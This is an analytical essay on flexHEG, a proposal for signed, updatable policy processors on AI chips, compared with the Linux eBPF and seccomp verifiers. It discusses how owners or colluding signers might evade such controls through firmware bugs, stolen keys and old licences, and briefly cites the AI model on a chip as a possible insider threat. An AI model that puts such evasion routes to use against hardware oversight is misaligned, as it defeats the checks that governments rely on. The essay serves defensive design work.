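The most detailed plan for putting updatable rules on AI chips is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small processor beside each AI chip would check how the owner uses it, and a group of signers, such as several governments, could change the rules the processor enforces after the chip is sold. Linux developers have spent more than a decade deciding what outside programs may do inside the kernel, and flexHEG's designers would face many of the same decisions.

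### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI chips themselves to verify international limits on AI development. A country may refuse to limit its own development unless it can check that its rivals do the same, but inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. In the proposed design, called flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip together with a guarantee processor, which can see the data and instructions going to and from the chip. The processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

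Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour placing the guarantee processor on the data path between chips, for example in the network card. There it can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure and control which other chips receive the key. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the processor can use the keys to limit which chips work together.

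The guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a treaty version in which every approving state has to sign. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a current one would lock down. The first versions might last only a month so that developers could replace them quickly if they found bugs.

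Most of this is still a plan. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms from deployable to speculative and put enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports flexHEG only as one layer among several, and notes that it depends on cooperation from very few companies, essentially Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes hardware that can slow a chip down, objects that existing proposals guard against people who should not have the chip but overlook the AI model running on it as a possible insider threat.

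### What the sources specify about the policy language

The flexHEG reports mostly treat rules as part of the guarantee processor's firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the update function hashes a firmware file and accepts it once it has counted k valid signatures from different authorised signers, without examining what the firmware does. Linux also accepts signed kernel modules without examining what they do, but a signed BPF program still has to pass the verifier.

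The same report briefly mentions that an update limited to changing a parameter file within a set range of values could need fewer signatures than a new system.

Petrie and Aarne discuss languages in more detail for a different purpose, declaring workloads. Developers might have to declare the operations in their workload so that the guarantee processor can check them. They could write each operation in general-purpose code such as C, which the report says would require care about security, or choose from a library of predefined operations. A library might be enough, because AI chips perform a limited range of mathematical operations. These declarations resemble unprivileged eBPF more than the policy does, because the chip's owner would write them. The report also notes that no static analysis can decide every question about a program. To avoid this limit, it suggests logging the operations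 as the chip performs them, so that nobody has to predict which branch a program will take.

David Dalrymple (Davidad), who originated flexHEG, proposed the closest idea to a verifier. He wanted rules to limit later rules, so that no future update could, for example, force a chip to report to an authority. According to Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, this would require a formal language for rules and a permanent layer of firmware to check each new rule against the limits. The firmware would have to be correct from the start, because nobody could update it. The language would have to be general enough for future needs and simple enough for people to work out what counts as a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues consider this most likely infeasible, at least in early versions.

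In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad is more optimistic about software. He cites a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA as showing that developers can write software without exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs easier to produce. He also wants authorities to be able to update policies about every ten minutes in an emergency.

None of these documents specifies an instruction set for rules, the memory a rule may read or the services it may call.

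Other researchers already use eBPF on AI hardware, but mainly to improve performance. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends Nvidia's open-source driver so that eBPF programs can manage the memory and scheduling of a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, and it also runs eBPF code on the GPU itself. An ordinary eBPF program is a single sequence of steps, but a GPU runs the same instruction on many threads at once. This can cause deadlocks, so the system needed a verifier that takes the threads into account. *The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) extends eBPF policies to network cards and memory switches. It gives four reasons for choosing eBPF: programs can be loaded while the system runs, they always finish, their helpers are safe, and each tenant can have separate permissions.

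Those are good reasons for an operator to use eBPF to tune a cluster, but they don't show that it would suit a policy the operator wants to escape. The GPU work also gives some reason for caution, because each new environment adds properties that the verifier has to check. In Linux, several soundness bugs arose when developers added a feature and older verifier code handled it wrongly.

### Who attacks whom

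| | Unprivileged eBPF in Linux | Policy program on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the program | The attacker | Approved signers |
| Who controls its inputs | Often the attacker | The owner, who may be the attacker |
| Who has the machine | Usually somebody else | The owner |
| What the attacker wants | Control of the kernel | Use of the chip without the rule |
| Who installs fixes | An administrator who wants them | An owner who may not want them |

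Most of the verifier exploits described earlier depend on a program the attacker has carefully written, so an owner who can't get a program signed can't use them. The chip is therefore safer from these exploits than Linux was in 2015, when any user could load eBPF programs, and closer to Android, where eBPF programs have to come from the signed system.

In other respects the chip is harder to protect, because its owner can study it for years, choose all its inputs and disconnect it from the network. The attacks Petrie and Aarne list include exploiting firmware flaws such as buffer overflows, exploiting rules that misclassify a workload, and stealing the keys that authorise devices. They expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. A state that openly breaks a treaty could assign thousands of experts to the attack.

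Signed policy programs on AI chips don't need perfect security, as long as breaking the rules costs most owners more than they gain. Software flaws are especially damaging by this standard because an attacker may be able to exploit the same flaw on every chip running that version of the policy software at little extra cost, whereas opening an enclosure takes work on every chip.

Under a treaty, the signers may be rival states that approve the rules for each other's chips. If enough of them collude or lose control of their keys, a chip may receive a validly signed program from a hostile author.

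### What a verifier adds to a signature

Honest signers could still sign a policy that reads a list of chips without checking its length. Reviewers may miss the mistake, as experienced Linux developers have missed similar ones. A sound verifier would reject that program, but it would accept a policy in which somebody had typed a limit of 2,560 instead of 256, because a wrong limit breaks no memory rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote. This protects against a sabotaged processor, but all three would enforce the wrong limit. The signers' best defence against such mistakes is to test the policy on cases with known answers before signing it. They can also run the verifier on their own computers before signing. Running it again on the chip helps if developers have since fixed a bug in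 the verifier.

A thief with k keys, or a government that coerces k signers, can sign a policy that allows everything, and the verifier will accept it. But the verifier can still prevent the policy from touching what surrounds it, such as the device's private keys, the list of authorised signers and the owner's data. If those remain intact, and replacing the signers takes more than k signatures, the honest parties can replace the stolen keys and issue a new policy. Under the pseudocode's rule, k signatures are enough to replace the whole firmware, including the code that checks signatures, so the honest parties could lose control of the device permanently. This is an inference from the pseudocode, and a real design could add protections. The program's author is hostile in this case, as in Linux, so a soundness bug in the verifier matters just as much as it does there.

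A verifier could also protect the owner from the signers. Davidad wants owners to be able to trust that no future update will turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance. An owner who distrusts the signers can't get that assurance from a signature, but would get it from a verifier that rejects any policy able to send data out.

The owner can also feed hostile inputs to a correct policy. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting computation, each chip sends its log of contributing chips along with its data. For a million sources, the log takes up about 30 megabytes. Signing the program doesn't protect against a malformed log. A sound verifier helps most here, because its guarantee covers every possible input, so no log can make the policy read or write outside its own memory. However, the verifier doesn't establish whether the log is true. It also doesn't check the fixed firmware that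 receives and unpacks the log before the policy runs. Most eBPF bugs in Linux were in that kind of code.

An old signed version is the hardest case for a verifier. A chip with a newer verifier will reject an old policy if the verifier detects a memory error in it, but will accept one whose only flaw is a weaker rule. Besides a stored version number, Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that names the lowest version allowed. A chip stops working if it runs too long without a new licence, so if licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months.

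Petrie and colleagues explain that the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block a "stop" message, so permission has to expire by itself. The licence also solves this problem, which Linux doesn't have. Signers can still misuse old versions. Aarne and Petrie describe an approving state that agrees to a stricter rule and then secretly extends the life of the old one for its own data centres. As one remedy, they suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a state can't approve two conflicting versions unnoticed.

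In these cases, a chip with an unsound verifier is about as secure as one that only checks signatures, as long as the verifier has no memory errors of its own and runs only after the signature check. The danger comes from loosening other protections because the verifier is there. Linux developers did this in 2015, when they opened eBPF to every user because they expected the verifier to reject unsafe programs. The equivalent on a chip would be to require fewer signatures for policies, or to give policies access to more data, because a verifier checks them. This inference from Linux suggests treating the verifier as a second barrier and setting permissions as if it might fail.

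### One rule written in three ways

Petrie and colleagues suggest that small clusters could be exempt from most other rules, because a small cluster can't train the most powerful models. To apply this exemption, the device has to confirm how many chips are linked and that the cluster can exchange only a little data with the outside, since it might otherwise be part of a larger cluster. Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming a cluster already does part of this. It begins with a declared list of the devices that will communicate, each with its own ID, and a chip can read another's data only after receiving a key.

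The three designs below are illustrations with invented numbers. In each, the guarantee processor hands out keys only if the rule permits the cluster. The basic rule allows at most 256 chips and at most 10 gigabits per second of bandwidth to the outside.

In the simplest design, the comparison is part of the fixed firmware and the signers supply only numbers:

```
version               7
expires               day 900
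most linked chips     256
most outside traffic  10 Gb/s
```

The firmware checks the signatures, confirms that the version is not older than the last one, and compares the two limits with its own measurements. It can also contain outer bounds that no signature can change, such as a range of 64 to 4,096 for the first limit. A thief with the signing keys could then raise that limit only to 4,096. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents: a signed licence carries a budget and an expiry date, and the hardware enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed.

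Now suppose the signers want to allow licensed sites 1,024 chips. If the firmware's authors didn't include a field for this, the table can't express it. A filter in the style of seccomp can, provided that the firmware's record includes the licence class:

```
 1   A = licence class
 2   if A is 2, go to 5
 3   A = number of linked chips
 4   if A > 256, go to 9, otherwise go to 7
 5   A = number of linked chips
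 6   if A > 1024, go to 9
 7   A = outside traffic in Gb/s
 8   if A <= 10, go to 10
 9   return "refuse"
10   return "allow"
```

The firmware fills in a small record before the filter runs, and a simple checker like seccomp's is enough.

An eBPF-style program could read the declared list and count the chips itself:

```
n = 0
for each entry in the declared list:
    if the entry's ID is not in the map "seen":
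        add the ID to "seen"
        n = n + 1
if n > 256, refuse
```

The verifier must now prove that the loop ends, that each read stays within a list whose length the owner chose, and that the program uses the map correctly. It would still accept a program that skipped the first entry in the list and so counted one chip too few. In return, the signers could change how the program counts chips without new firmware, for instance to count groups of chips or to add up the chips used over a month.

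| | Parameter table | Seccomp-style filter | eBPF-style program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to trust besides the signature check | Fixed comparisons and the counting code | A small checker, an interpreter and the counting code | A large verifier, an interpreter or compiler, maps and helpers |
| Change 256 to 512 | New table | New filter | New program |
| Add an exception for licensed sites | New firmware, unless a field exists | New filter, if the record includes the licence | New program |
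| Count chips in a new way | New firmware | New firmware | New program |
| Limit the total over a month | New firmware | New firmware that adds a running total to the record | New program that keeps the total in a map |

The first two designs still need code that reads the owner's list and counts the chips. That code is in the fixed firmware and can contain the same mistakes, but it changes rarely, so developers can test it for longer and perhaps prove it correct. In an eBPF-style design, signers would write new counting code for each policy.

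### Design choices that follow from the Linux record

The following recommendations are inferences from Linux and Windows, since the evidence comes from kernels and not from AI chips.

A policy should read a small record of fixed size, because access to it is easy to check. Seccomp's checker only has to compare positions with a constant, whereas the eBPF verifier has to track packet lengths, and that tracking failed in CVE-2026-43030. If a policy depends on a 30-megabyte log from another chip, firmware should first reduce the log to a few totals and copy them to memory that the owner's software can't change, as io_uring does for its filters. Designers also need to decide what happens when the record grows, a problem that made io_uring's developers revise their interface within a day.

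The policy language should also have no pointers, so that it needs no rule on pointer arithmetic like the one that failed in CVE-2022-23222. A language without pointers can still fail, as nf_tables did, so the checker should list the few valid positions and refuse all others.

A policy program should be able to call few services, or none. The bpf_sys_bpf crash showed that a service can fail even on arguments that the verifier approved. A policy about cluster size only needs to return an answer.

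The chip should interpret policies rather than compile them. Compiling adds another step that can turn a correct policy into a wrong one, as CVE-2021-29154 and the LoongArch error show. Linux compiles filters because they may run on every packet or system call. A policy on cluster size has to run only when a cluster forms, and fixed encryption hardware would handle the data, so an interpreter's slowness would matter little. One of Jann Horn's Spectre attacks did use the kernel's BPF interpreter, but it relied on running the attacker's code on the same processor as the kernel. A guarantee processor that runs only signed code and doesn't execute instructions speculatively would be much harder to attack this way.

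Run-time checks would add little overhead for the same reason, and the interpreter should make them even after a checker has approved the policy. They must not depend on the checker's conclusions, as the original limits on pointer arithmetic in Linux did. Run-time checks can also have errors of their own, as in the Windows font driver. An interpreter for the filter above has only a handful of operations, so developers could test each one or prove it correct.

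If a run-time check fails, the interpreter still has to return a decision. Refusing is the safer way to enforce the rule, but one faulty policy could then idle every chip that installed it, much as the rejected Cilium programs cut off a whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among their design goals. Falling back to the previous policy would limit the disruption, but would give an owner who can trigger the failure a reason to do so. A restrictive fallback, such as permission to run only small clusters, would keep the chips partly usable and give owners less reason to trigger the failure.

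The keys should also be held in a unit separate from the policy, which receives only "allow" or "refuse" from it. eBPF programs have no such separation from the rest of the kernel. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor generates the session keys, signs statements about the chip and decides which updates to accept. If the policy runs in the same memory, an error in it could expose all three functions. With a separate unit, an attacker who defeats one policy could get a wrong answer from it but could not forge statements or approve updates. Petrie and Aarne's idea of requiring different numbers of signatures for different updates fits this arrangement. Changes to numbers would need few signatures, changes to a filter would need more, and changes to firmware or the list of signers would need the most.

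### Will future rules need a richer language?

The strongest objection to a small language is that nobody knows what AI rules will need to check. flexHEG is meant to be flexible, and Petrie and Aarne require a processor that can run general-purpose logic because both the technology and the rules are changing quickly. Their examples include detecting whether a developer is using reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding results) and checking that a developer ran safety tests properly, neither of which can be done by comparing two numbers.

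The repeated requests for eBPF in seccomp lend this objection some support. A limited language also moves work into other code, as Jia and colleagues argued that the eBPF verifier's limits move work into helper functions. For example, if a chip's filters can't keep counts, its firmware has to keep them.

But many of the rules that Petrie and colleagues list are simple once the device has the facts. They limit the computation behind a model, the amount of training data, the number of linked chips or a score on a test. The code that establishes those facts is the difficult part. Petrie and Aarne consider having a language model on the device review logs for signs of disguised work. A verifier could ensure that such code stays within its own memory, but not that the model's judgement is right. So a richer policy language would not by itself make these rules trustworthy.

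This suggests running the complicated code that recognises a kind of workload in an isolated compartment, where it would return one number. A small filter would then decide what to do with that number. Changes to the recogniser could go through a slower process with more signatures, and an error in it could produce a false answer but not expose the keys. Part of the objection remains, because authorities could not respond within Davidad's ten minutes if a new danger required a kind of measurement that did not already exist. The choice therefore depends on whether future rules will mostly change the limits on known quantities or need new quantities, and experience with AI chips has not yet settled this.

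### Fewer testers, less code and slower repairs

Many users, researchers and companies look for errors in Linux's eBPF. A guarantee processor would have far fewer outside testers at first, and the people most motivated to examine it might keep what they found secret. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, which would let outsiders test the checker and interpreter on ordinary computers. This would help find software errors but not hardware faults.

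If the design is small, proofs could make up for some of the missing testers. Keel, the verified proof checker, needed about ten lines of proof for each line of C, but a checker for forward-only filters would be much smaller than Keel or the eBPF verifier. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security code on some of its GPUs' internal processors, so chip makers may already have some of the necessary skills. They warn that a state taking part in the design could hide weaknesses in complex parts that are hard to verify, so a simple design also helps against sabotage.

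Chips compare worst with Linux on repairs. Linux developers corrected CVE-2026-31413 within weeks, and administrators had good reason to install the fix. On a chip, several governments may have to agree to a fix, and then the owner, who might prefer the flaw, has to cooperate. Short licences speed up installation, but they burden operators and give more power to whoever issues them. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had found a way around its own restrictions could refuse to sign any update and so disable everyone else's chips. They propose letting a majority extend the life of the current version, which would keep the chips working but leave any flaw in that version unfixed.

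The baseline ruleset would be the slowest part to repair. It is a permanent set of permissions that guarantees owners some use of their chips even if the signers withdraw everything else. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the owner's cooperation. Linux has no equivalent, because an administrator can replace any part of the kernel. Since an error in it could last as long as the chip, the baseline ruleset has the strongest case for the simplest design, which is a few fixed numbers and a comparison that its developers have proved correct.
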